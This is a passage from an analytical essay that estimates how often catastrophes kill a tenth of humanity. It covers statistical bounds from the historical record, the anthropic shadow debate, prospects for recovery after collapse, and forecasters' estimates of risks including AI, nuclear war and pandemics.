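The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of at least one event is 2.5 per cent. That chance is 1 − exp(−m), so m is about 0.025 events per thousand years, or a 0.003 per cent chance a year. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of no more than one event is 2.5 per cent. That chance is exp(−m) × (1 + m), so m is about 5.6 events per thousand years, or 0.56 per cent a year. The chance of at least one such event in a century is therefore between 0.25 and 43 per cent.

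The same calculation for longer records and smaller disasters gives narrower ranges.

| Record | Events | Simple rate per year | 95% range per year | 95% range per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% events in the last 1,000 years | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003–0.56% | 0.25–43% |
| 10% events in the last 2,250 years, counting the Plague of Justinian | 2 | 0.09% | 0.011–0.32% | 1.1–27% |
| 1% events since 1500 | 11 | 2.1% | 1.0–3.7% | 65–98% |

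The first range includes the direct count's 0.09 per cent, Steinhardt's 0.2 per cent and even Davies's 0.3 per cent, so a record with one event is consistent with all three.

The result also depends on the starting date, which people choose knowing when the Black Death happened. A count that starts in 1353, just after the plague's first wave in Europe, includes no 10% events in 673 years. That record fits badly with rates above about 0.45 per cent a year but is compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

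Only more events can narrow the range much. With 16 events, the true rate would probably be within about 60 per cent of the estimate, but at one event per thousand years, observing 16 would take 16,000 years of good records. This is why Steinhardt and others extrapolate from smaller disasters instead.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The length of time humans have survived limits how likely extinction can have been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes has been constant, the usual hazard formula gives the chance of surviving that long.

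If the annual risk of extinction were about 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider higher rates practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 10 per cent, so they think the true rate is probably lower than that. Over a century, these limits are about 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

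These figures show how badly a rate fits the record. The probability that the rate is true also depends on what someone believed before seeing the record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with other evidence. A typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1.8 in a million, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Both are consistent with the limits. The evidence on volcanoes is less tidy. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 1.1 million years, and another at one every 17,000 years. The second rate is about five times the limit of 1 in 87,000. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that it also breaks their limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below it.)

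However, an eruption of that size need not kill everyone. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. People in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, although some researchers think the eruption nearly wiped out humanity.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become less severe. They do not cover nuclear weapons, and a natural disease might spread further now because people travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for such a disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have raised the natural risk at least 14-fold under the most cautious limit, or 870-fold under the strictest.

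Roman describes an argument by J. R. Gott that uses the same 200,000 years but leads to a much vaguer conclusion. Gott assumed that people today are not living at a special moment in humanity's lifespan. If so, there is a 95 per cent chance that the present falls in the middle 95 per cent of that lifespan, and humanity would have between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. Roman doubts the assumption because population and technology have changed so fast in recent decades.

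### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can observe a past in which humanity died out. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that this makes the record of natural disasters understate the danger. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use that term for the disasters that would have left nobody here to find their traces.

Their simplest example concerns a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period. If it happens, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9 per cent, have had an eruption. Someone who estimated the chance of an eruption from the surviving planets would therefore get 9 per cent, when the true chance was 50 per cent, or 5.5 times as high.

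If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the size of the underestimate is:

True chance / chance among survivors = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

The ratio increases as Q gets smaller. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to a disaster that nobody could survive. They think the problem affects estimates based mainly on traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic deposits. Counting asteroids through telescopes largely avoids it.

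Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had raised the same worry about events that could destroy whole regions of space. They used the date Earth formed as evidence because the bias could not affect it. If such events were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe struck. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that these events happen on average less than once every 2.5 billion years.

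Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the shadow could distort their limits. They supposed that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past. In one model, humans reach that stage by chance in a single step. Even if that step is extremely unlikely, the limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that reached the stage would also have reached it quickly, and so would have short pasts. Two other models, with several steps or a chance that grows over time, gave similar results unless reaching the stage early was almost impossible.

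The limits fail only if a species needs a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to become able to study its past. Every species that could do so would then have a long past, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed time is implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

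### Why the shadow may not exist

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the record needs no correction for survivorship. Survivors tend to have few catastrophes in their past, but their survival is also evidence that the danger is low, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose that, besides the 1,000 dangerous planets, there are 1,000 calmer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 10 per cent and the chance of surviving one is again 10 per cent. Of the calm planets, 900 have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the other 100. People who find no eruption in their planet's past could be on any of 500 dangerous planets or 900 calm ones, so the chance that theirs is dangerous is 500/1,400, or 36 per cent. That chance would be the same if eruptions were harmless. People who do find an eruption could be on any of 50 dangerous planets or 10 calm ones, so theirs is five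 times as likely to be dangerous as calm. If eruptions were harmless, the odds would be the same, at 500 to 100. The deaths make no difference because they remove the same share of the planets that had eruptions, whether those planets are dangerous or calm.

The shadow argument is wrong because it compares survivors' records but ignores that 910 calm planets have survivors and only 550 dangerous ones do. Thomas also imagines a woman on Mars who studies Earth's history and could not have died in its eruptions, so she would treat the record as ordinary evidence. Someone on Earth with the same facts should reach the same conclusion, because living on Earth and not on Mars gives them no further information about volcanoes. By the same reasoning, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original limits need no adjustment, even if humans needed a fixed time before they could study their past.

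An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, supports the same conclusion with a two-round game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random and can switch guns if they survive the first round. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, and one who switches has about one in 1,000. Surviving the first round is clearly evidence about which gun the player picked, even though nobody can observe their own death. One commenter objected that people should take their own existence for granted when judging the evidence, but later withdrew the objection.

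The post leaves one way to defend the shadow, which requires a very large number of inhabited planets and requires people to reason as if they were a random pick from only those observers at the same point in their own planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for different species on different planets, and the post rejects conclusions that depend so heavily on such a choice. Thomas's case seems stronger, because the evidence in the planet example can be counted directly.

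For 10% events the dispute hardly matters, because most people survive and can record what happened. Suppose the chance of such an event in a century is 10 per cent, and one in 100 such events leads to extinction. Then Q, the chance that humanity survives the event, is 0.99, and Ćirković and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Even if they are right, the record would understate the chance of a 10% event by only about 1 per cent.

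### Which errors raise the estimate and which lower it

The errors push in different directions, and some affect regional depopulations more than 10% events.

| Problem | Effect on the rate of regional depopulations | Effect on the rate of 10% events | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers favour famous ruins and regions with downturns | Too high | Small | Surveys of regions chosen before anyone knows how they fared |
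| Old disasters left no written record | Too low | Slightly too low | Burials, pathogen DNA and radiocarbon dates from India, West Africa and other gaps |
| Chroniclers and censuses exaggerate losses | Too high | Too high | Independent checks from tax records, pollen and DNA |
| Researchers split or merge societies and events | Either way | Either way | Counts by fixed region and fixed period |
| Neighbours share causes | Range too narrow | Too low, if calculated from regional rates as though they were independent | Precisely dated population and climate records for neighbouring regions |
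| There are very few events | Moderate uncertainty | Very large uncertainty, either way | Longer records, and tests of whether small disasters predict large ones |
| Nobody survives to record extinction | Negligible | About 1% too low at most | None needed |

For 10% events, the most useful improvement would be a better estimate of the death toll from the Plague of Justinian, because removing that plague from the list would halve the direct count. Ancient DNA could show how far it spread beyond the Mediterranean. But even with an exact death toll, the list would have only one or two events, and the upper end of the range of rates would be at least about 30 times the lower end.

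## Whether humanity would recover from an unprecedented loss

No recorded disaster is known to have killed much more than a tenth of the world's people, so nobody can count how often humanity recovered from losing half or more. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would take events that were either very improbable in the past or entirely new, which leaves deep uncertainty. Researchers have to reason from smaller losses and from what would be left for survivors to use. They disagree more about whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society than about whether anyone would survive.

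### The case for recovery

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died. According to A Happier World's summary of his reasoning, people have rebuilt after terrible losses before, as Europeans did after the Black Death. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima, but a limited rail service was running within days and the city regained its former population within a decade. A 99 per cent loss today would leave 80 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. The survivors would have today's libraries, metal tools and machines to take apart and copy, and some would be engineers or farmers.

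Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because help often came from outside. The rest of Japan could send people and supplies to Hiroshima, and the population of the Americas recovered largely through newcomers. After a worldwide loss there would be no outside help, so the argument for recovery depends mainly on what the survivors would inherit.

### Rodriguez's three scenarios

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, whom MacAskill advised, asked whether the survivors of a global catastrophe would die out within about a generation. She worked through three cases.

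| Share killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Survivors after hunger, violence and later disasters | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10–100 million at first, if civilisation collapses everywhere | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
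| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

She calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence about the last case, but her summary and calculations show that she meant the opposite. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Rodriguez argues that survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm and fish. She calls this the grace period. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years if nothing spoiled, so spoilage would be the limit. For four billion people, her written analysis gives a grace period of several months to a year, but *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) quotes her as saying that the grain would last a week or two. The difference hardly affects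 the chance of extinction but greatly affects how many people would starve.

Some places would suffer less than others. In models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator. Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Africa. One commenter agreed that some crops could grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but pointed out that farmers mostly plant them far from there. Without long-distance transport, the seeds might not be available where they could grow.

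Humanity could recover from a very small number of people. Rodriguez puts the minimum at between 100 and 1,000, close to Hanson's threshold of 100 survivors. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. If the 800,000 survivors were scattered in bands of ten, each band would be too small to recover on its own, but Rodriguez calculates that it would have to cross an area only about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another.

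Her case that some group would survive rests on a simple formula. If there are n groups, each with a chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

Chance that every group dies out = p^n

Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a probability p of dying out, independently of the others. Rodriguez thinks that p is at most 90 per cent for groups of that size, which makes the chance of extinction at most about 1 in 5,000. If p were 99 per cent, the chance of extinction would be about 45 per cent.

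The assumption of independence matters even more than p. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared threat, such as a lasting disease or a worse winter than expected, gives every group a 99.9 per cent chance of dying out, and that each group's chance is otherwise slightly below 90 per cent, so the average is still 90 per cent. The chance of extinction then rises from 0.02 per cent to about 4.6 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups' fates would make her figures too low, but argues that scattered groups with little contact would have fairly separate fates. That is reasonable for floods and local epidemics but less so for a worldwide winter.

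Commenters criticised her from both sides. One thought her far too gloomy about the 50 per cent case, because half as many people would need half as much food and could use just the best half of the farmland and oil wells. The commenter added that the Black Death and smallpox did not reduce food production per survivor, although crops did fail in parts of the Americas. Another replied that frightened workers might stay at home during a pandemic and shut industry down anyway. A third worried that survivors might regain the use of leftover weapons before restoring treaties and law.

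Rodriguez describes her work as a first step. She spent about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other, and another on whether droughts, storms and disease could wipe them out. Her conclusion that a 50 per cent loss would not lead to extinction seems solid, because so many things would have to go wrong at once for everyone to die, but her conclusion about a 99.99 per cent loss is much more of a guess.

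### How long the population would take to grow back

A population that grows by a share g each year becomes R times as large in ln(R) / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the interview, Rodriguez uses the peak growth rate of the world's population, 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and estimates that recovering from a 90 per cent loss would take about a century. At 1 per cent, which she takes as typical of farming societies, it would take about 240 years.

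An assumed growth rate of 1 per cent a year is much too high for farming societies. The world's population grew from roughly 200 million around the year 500 to half a billion around 1500, or about 0.09 per cent a year. People with empty land can multiply faster, but after the Black Death Europe took two centuries to recover from a loss of at most half, which implies growth of at most 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, recovery would take about 660 years after a 90 per cent loss and about 2,700 years after a 99.99 per cent loss. At 0.09 per cent, recovery from a 99.99 per cent loss would take about 10,000 years.

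Survivors who understood germs and clean water would lose fewer children than medieval parents did, so recovery may take less time than estimated. But growth might also fail to return. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that populations do not automatically grow as fast as they have in the past few centuries.

### The rungless ladder

Kemp thinks that modern societies would find it much harder to recover than ancient ones did. He compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it. A farmer who lost a king in 2000 BC could carry on farming, but most people in rich countries today no longer know how to farm. Miners have also dug up the most accessible fuels and ores, and the climate may become less stable than it was when farming began.

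**Fuels.** MacAskill shares this worry. In a 2022 post reproduced on the website upcarta, he makes an exception for a world that has used up all its fossil fuels. He cites Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and concluded that industrialising again without them would be difficult. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) quotes Dartnell's sketch of an alternative, in which windmills and water wheels generate electricity for trains and trams. Dartnell thinks such a society could avoid most combustion but not all of it, because making steel, bricks and cement takes a great deal of heat, which is hard to get from a simple windmill.

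Rodriguez answers that plenty of coal is still within reach. She says one surface mine in Montana holds more coal than people burned in roughly the first 60 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that survivors could dig it out with shovels. They could also make charcoal from wood, as Brazil does on a large scale. Forests would probably spread over abandoned farmland, as they did in central Italy after the Black Death, so wood might be plentiful. So industry could probably start again somewhere, but coal in Montana would be little use to survivors in New Zealand. Each recovery would also leave less coal for the next one.

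The case for recovery is stronger for metals than for coal, which can be burned only once, because most of the iron and copper people have mined is still in buildings, cables and machines. If 800,000 people survived, there would be about 10,000 times as much of this metal per person as today, and melting scrap is easier than smelting poor ore. Other materials are harder to replace. Survivors could not melt down old tyres to make new ones, and they would have less phosphorus for fertiliser, though farmers managed without mined phosphorus for most of history.

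**Skills.** Rodriguez takes seriously the cases in which people failed to feed themselves. The more than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, though the Inuit lived there comfortably. But about 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who grow most of their own food. If a disaster killed people at random, about 200,000 of 800,000 survivors would be such farmers. Disasters don't kill at random, however, and one that ruined tropical harvests would hit many of these farmers hardest.

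Advanced skills would be easier to lose. Builders stopped making Roman concrete for well over a thousand years, although they could see it in the buildings around them. Rodriguez cites a claim that some Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire, which fits the idea that small groups have too few learners to replace their best teachers. One speaker in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* uses the ruins of Rome and Egypt to argue that great structures are "worthless without a society around them".

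Survivors today would have printed books, unlike the successors of Roman builders. Books rot within years in humid places but can last for centuries in dry ones, so some libraries would probably survive. Rodriguez's best example of rapid copying is nineteenth-century Japan, which sent people to Europe to study machines and bring some home to take apart. But survivors working from rusted engines could not ask the people who made them for help, as the Japanese could.

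Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill's argument that global warming would be unlikely to cause a collapse directly. He says farming would suffer in the tropics, but richer countries could adapt and thawing land in the far north would become usable. This does not address Kemp's worry. Survivors of a collapse would no longer have rich countries' money or technology, and a village that cannot import grain is more vulnerable to erratic harvests than to a somewhat warmer average. Rodriguez has since become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

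### Whether a collapse could be irrecoverable

In an irrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain their former numbers or technology. This could happen even if Rodriguez is right that extinction is unlikely.

The historical evidence is best for the early stages of recovery. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp says that the first states also arose separately in five regions, typically about 3,000 years after farming intensified. He thinks they needed food that rulers could see, steal and store, such as grain. People in New Guinea began farming about as early as Egyptians did, but they grew bananas, yams and taro and never formed a state. Survivors with wheat, rice and maize would have the kind of food that supported the first states, so states would probably form again.

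The return of industry is harder to predict because industrialisation began only once, in Britain, roughly 10,000 years after farming began. If its chance of starting was the same every year, that single case is compatible with an average wait of about 2,700 to 400,000 years. Rodriguez's best guess for a full recovery is a couple of thousand years at the longest, because survivors would know that engines and electricity were possible and would have examples to copy. Those advantages should shorten the wait considerably, but no past case shows by how much.

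A long wait for recovery would not be very dangerous in itself. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk of natural extinction at no more than 1 in 87,000 a year, which amounts to at most about 3 per cent over 2,700 years and 11 per cent over 10,000 years. This limit is based on a past in which humans were mostly few and scattered, as the survivors would be.

A lasting failure to recover is a greater danger than extinction during a slow recovery. Geruso and Spears argue that technological progress depends on having enough people, so a small population that stopped growing might also stop inventing. Wiblin and Rodriguez discuss the possibility that survivors would rebuild with coal, damage the climate and collapse repeatedly, with less fuel left each time. Haydn Belfield, a researcher who commented on A Happier World's summary, considers both extinction and irrecoverable collapse unlikely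 after a global collapse, but says neither can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world.

### What could be tested

Nobody can run an experiment on the whole argument, but researchers could test parts of it.

| Step | What supports it now | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups stay alive | Good evidence from smaller disasters; conjecture that groups' fates would be mostly independent | Counts of isolated populations that died out, by size; trials of hardy crops in the tropics |
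| The population grows back | Good evidence for losses up to about half | Growth rates after larger regional losses that newcomers did not make up |
| Survivors keep or relearn skills | Mixed evidence, from Japan's copying to lost Roman concrete | Volunteers who try to farm and work metal using only books and scrap |
| Industry returns | One past case; conjecture that leftovers would speed it up | Maps of coal that people could dig by hand; small ironworks that run on charcoal and scrap |

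Some of these tests would take little time or money. Rodriguez suggests giving people a survival guide and basic camping supplies and seeing whether they can light a fire and gather a meal, which she thinks would take 3 to 30 hours. The coal maps would probably be more useful, because a lack of fuel is the one obstacle to recovery that MacAskill and Kemp both worry about.

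## What the rates imply for the coming century

How well humanity could recover from a huge loss matters less if such a loss is unlikely. The historical rates for 10% events give a first estimate of its likelihood. At Steinhardt's rate of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of a century without such an event is exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent. The other rates give a wide range of probabilities.

| Basis of the rate | Rate per year | Chance of no 10% event in a century |
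|---|---|---|
| Black Death alone, in about 2,250 years | 0.04% | 96% |
| Black Death and Plague of Justinian | 0.09% | 91% |
| Steinhardt's extrapolation from 1% events | 0.2% | 82% |
| Davies's rate for pandemics as bad as the Black Death | 0.3% | 74% |
| Steinhardt's rate plus his estimate for AI | 0.65% | 52% |

Steinhardt estimated the effect of AI for only 25 years. The last row assumes that the danger stays that high for a century, which he did not predict. Because the record contains only two events, it is compatible on its own with any chance between about 73 and 99 per cent.

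### Why other rates do not belong in the table

Historians know far more about how often states end than about how often a tenth of humanity dies, but the first rate can't be used to estimate the second, because a state can end without many deaths. At 0.31 per cent a year, a state has a 74 per cent chance of lasting a century. This is the same figure as in Davies's row, but the match is not evidence about the risk of mass depopulation.

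Regional downturns do involve population loss, but they are just as hard to convert into a global risk. If each affected region lost half its people, those regions would have to contain a fifth of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, to produce a 10% global loss. That is more than the population of India, and the losses would all have to happen in the same ten years. Most of the downturns that Riris and colleagues found were much slower, and nobody knows how often so many regions decline at once.

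### What forecasters expect

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask forecasters and people who study the dangers. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part. Roughly half were experts on particular dangers, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

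The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a tournament in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, which is stricter than the definition of a 10% event, which can take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, it is doubtful that any recorded event clearly meets the tournament's definition. The Black Death is a borderline case, because its first wave in Europe lasted about five years.

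Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the tournament to ask whether faster science is worth its dangers. He converts forecasts of pandemics into yearly rates with a formula that works equally well for all causes together:

Rate per year = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Here P is the forecast chance that the event happens within T years. The superforecasters' P is 0.09 and T is 77 (2023 to 2100), which gives 0.12 per cent a year. The experts' P of 0.20 gives 0.29 per cent a year.

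Clancy also derives rates of 0.15 and 0.7 per cent a year from the tournament, which measure the chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being useful. They include the chance that AI makes the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year, and leave out catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens. Economic growth accounts for 25 of the roughly 42 percentage points behind the experts' 0.7 per cent. If the two rates were mistaken for rates of catastrophe, they would imply an 86 per cent and an approximately 50 per cent chance of a century without one. The experts' actual forecast of catastrophe implies a 75 per cent chance.

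There are reasons to doubt both groups. One commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to these dangers, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

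By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This weakens the superforecasters' low figure somewhat, since they had doubted the progress that makes AI dangerous, but it doesn't show how dangerous that progress is.

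In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe will kill more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. For a catastrophe from any cause, the estimate was 15 per cent in the rapid scenario.

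Subtracting the AI risk from the total in the rapid scenario leaves a chance of about 5 or 6 per cent from all other causes, or roughly 0.08 per cent a year. This is close to the 0.09 per cent a year from counting the two plagues. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the result suggests that the experts accept something like the historical rate for old dangers and add the risk from AI to it.

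Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus are much more pessimistic. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), 413 of them put the chance of such a fall within a five-year period at some point by 2100 at 35 per cent. The question counts any net fall in population, not only deaths, though it is hard to see what else could cause so large a fall so quickly.

| Forecasters | Chance by 2100 | Rate per year | Chance of a century without the event |
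|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 0.12% | 88% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | 15% | 0.22% | 80% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 20% | 0.29% | 75% |
| Metaculus users | 35% | about 0.6% | about 56% |

The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same after 2100, but the AI experts' answers suggest that it falls over time. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100, so the yearly risk halves after 2050.

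Other surveys of catastrophe use much lower thresholds. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same survey, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the deaths in a 10% event today, so these answers don't belong in the table either.

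### Adjusting the historical rate

A forecaster who thinks the world has changed can start from the historical rate and adjust it one cause at a time:

Adjusted rate = (r₁ × f₁) + (r₂ × f₂) + … + n₁ + n₂ + …

Each r is the historical rate for one cause, such as famine. Each f is the share of that danger remaining after modern protections, so 1 means no change and 0.5 means half the danger is gone. Each n is the rate for a hazard that did not exist before. Writing the factors out lets readers see which one they disagree with.

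The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) adjusted a historical rate downward. It counted four large natural pandemics in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemics that began in 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. At that rate, 4 per cent a year, the chance of another within ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5 per cent. The six forecasters' estimates ranged from 10 to 30 per cent, and their combined estimate was 22 per cent. That is about 2.5 per cent a year, so f is about 0.6.

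The same method can lower Steinhardt's figure of 0.2 per cent, which is based on eleven 1% events: six famines, three epidemics and two wars. Dividing the figure in those proportions gives a starting rate for each cause.

| Cause | Starting rate per year | Share of danger left | Adjusted rate per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 0.109% | 0.1 | 0.011% | Grain trade and storage; no famine on the list killed more than 1.7% of humanity |
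| Epidemics | 0.055% | 0.6 | 0.033% | Samotsvety's discount for natural pandemics |
| War | 0.036% | 1 | 0.036% | No protection that most people would accept |
| Total | 0.2% | | 0.08% | |

At 0.08 per cent a year, the chance of a century without a 10% event rises from 82 to 92 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the lower risk of famine. If trade and storage have removed only half of that risk, the rate would be 0.12 per cent a year and the chance 88 per cent. The 0.6 for epidemics is also doubtful, because it comes from pandemics that killed far less than a tenth of humanity. A vaccine that arrives after a year might save fewer people in a faster or deadlier pandemic. The starting rate already includes the quiet decades since 1961, so the method counts some of the protection twice. Correcting this would raise the total only to about 0.09 per cent a year.

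New hazards raise the rate above 0.08 per cent a year. The AI experts' 10 per cent chance by 2100 in the rapid scenario adds about 0.14 per cent a year. Clancy reports that the tournament's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 4 per cent, which adds about 0.05 per cent a year. Nuclear war adds another 0.05 per cent if the chance of one starting is 0.5 per cent a year and one in ten such wars kills a tenth of humanity, though both the 0.5 per cent and the one in ten are invented. The total is 0.32 per cent a year, which lowers the chance of a century without a 10% event to 73 per cent.

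The more hopeful forecasts, 2 per cent for AI in the slow scenario and the superforecasters' 0.85 per cent for engineered pathogens, lower the total risk to 0.17 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding mass depopulation over the coming century then rises considerably, to 84 per cent.

Adding up the risks from each hazard can also count the same disaster twice. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the deaths might appear under both AI and engineered pathogens. Some of the AI experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

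Long lists of hazards can also inflate estimates of total risk, because the guesses for each hazard add up. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5 per cent, because 1 per cent would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who gave each of eight unfamiliar hazards a 5 per cent chance would estimate a 34 per cent chance of at least one disaster without having learned anything about any of them.

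### How far an estimate can stray from the record

The count of two plagues is compatible with a chance of about 1 to 27 per cent that a 10% event happens in a given century. Forecasters need to explain what changed only if their estimate falls outside that range.

An optimist who puts the chance at 1 per cent in a century is assuming a rate of 0.01 per cent a year, a ninth of the direct count, and has to explain the difference by some new protection. The tournament's forecasts for natural pandemics are nearly as low. Clancy reports that the superforecasters put the chance that a natural pathogen kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the experts at 1.5 per cent, which are rates of about 0.013 and 0.02 per cent a year. The direct count of 0.09 per cent consists entirely of plagues, so these forecasts imply that the danger from natural disease has fallen to between a seventh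 and a fifth of its old level. If the Plague of Justinian killed less than a tenth of humanity, as seems likely, the danger need only have fallen two- to threefold.

Antibiotics, clean water and vaccines could plausibly account for a fall of that size, but an optimist still has to explain why a new virus would not kill as many people. The quiet since 1961 is not enough evidence, because it fits the old rates fairly well.

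A 50 per cent chance this century of an event that kills 10 per cent of the world's population requires a rate of 0.69 per cent a year. Steinhardt's rate for the old causes is at most 0.2 per cent a year, so new hazards would have to account for at least 70 per cent of the danger. If the rate for the old causes is only 0.09 per cent, new hazards account for 87 per cent. Someone who gives such a high estimate is therefore mostly making a claim about AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, and should say which of them dominates and how it would kill 800 million people.

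Steinhardt attributes 10 of his 15 percentage points to AI. The Metaculus figure is harder to interpret because hundreds of forecasters contributed to it without agreeing on a cause. It could reflect widespread fear of AI, fear of nuclear war, or a tendency to choose moderate-looking percentages.

### Whether the past can limit new dangers

The most serious objection to using base rates at all is that the historical record can't put an upper limit on the risk of a new kind of catastrophe. Before the first one happens, the number of past cases is zero whether the danger is tiny or enormous. No one has ever died in an engineered pandemic, for example, and no war between two nuclear powers has led to a nuclear exchange.

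The wide disagreement about AI risk supports the objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the group that was worried about AI put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, even after weeks of discussing each other's arguments. A disagreement of more than a hundredfold would be hard to sustain about earthquakes, because both sides could count past cases.

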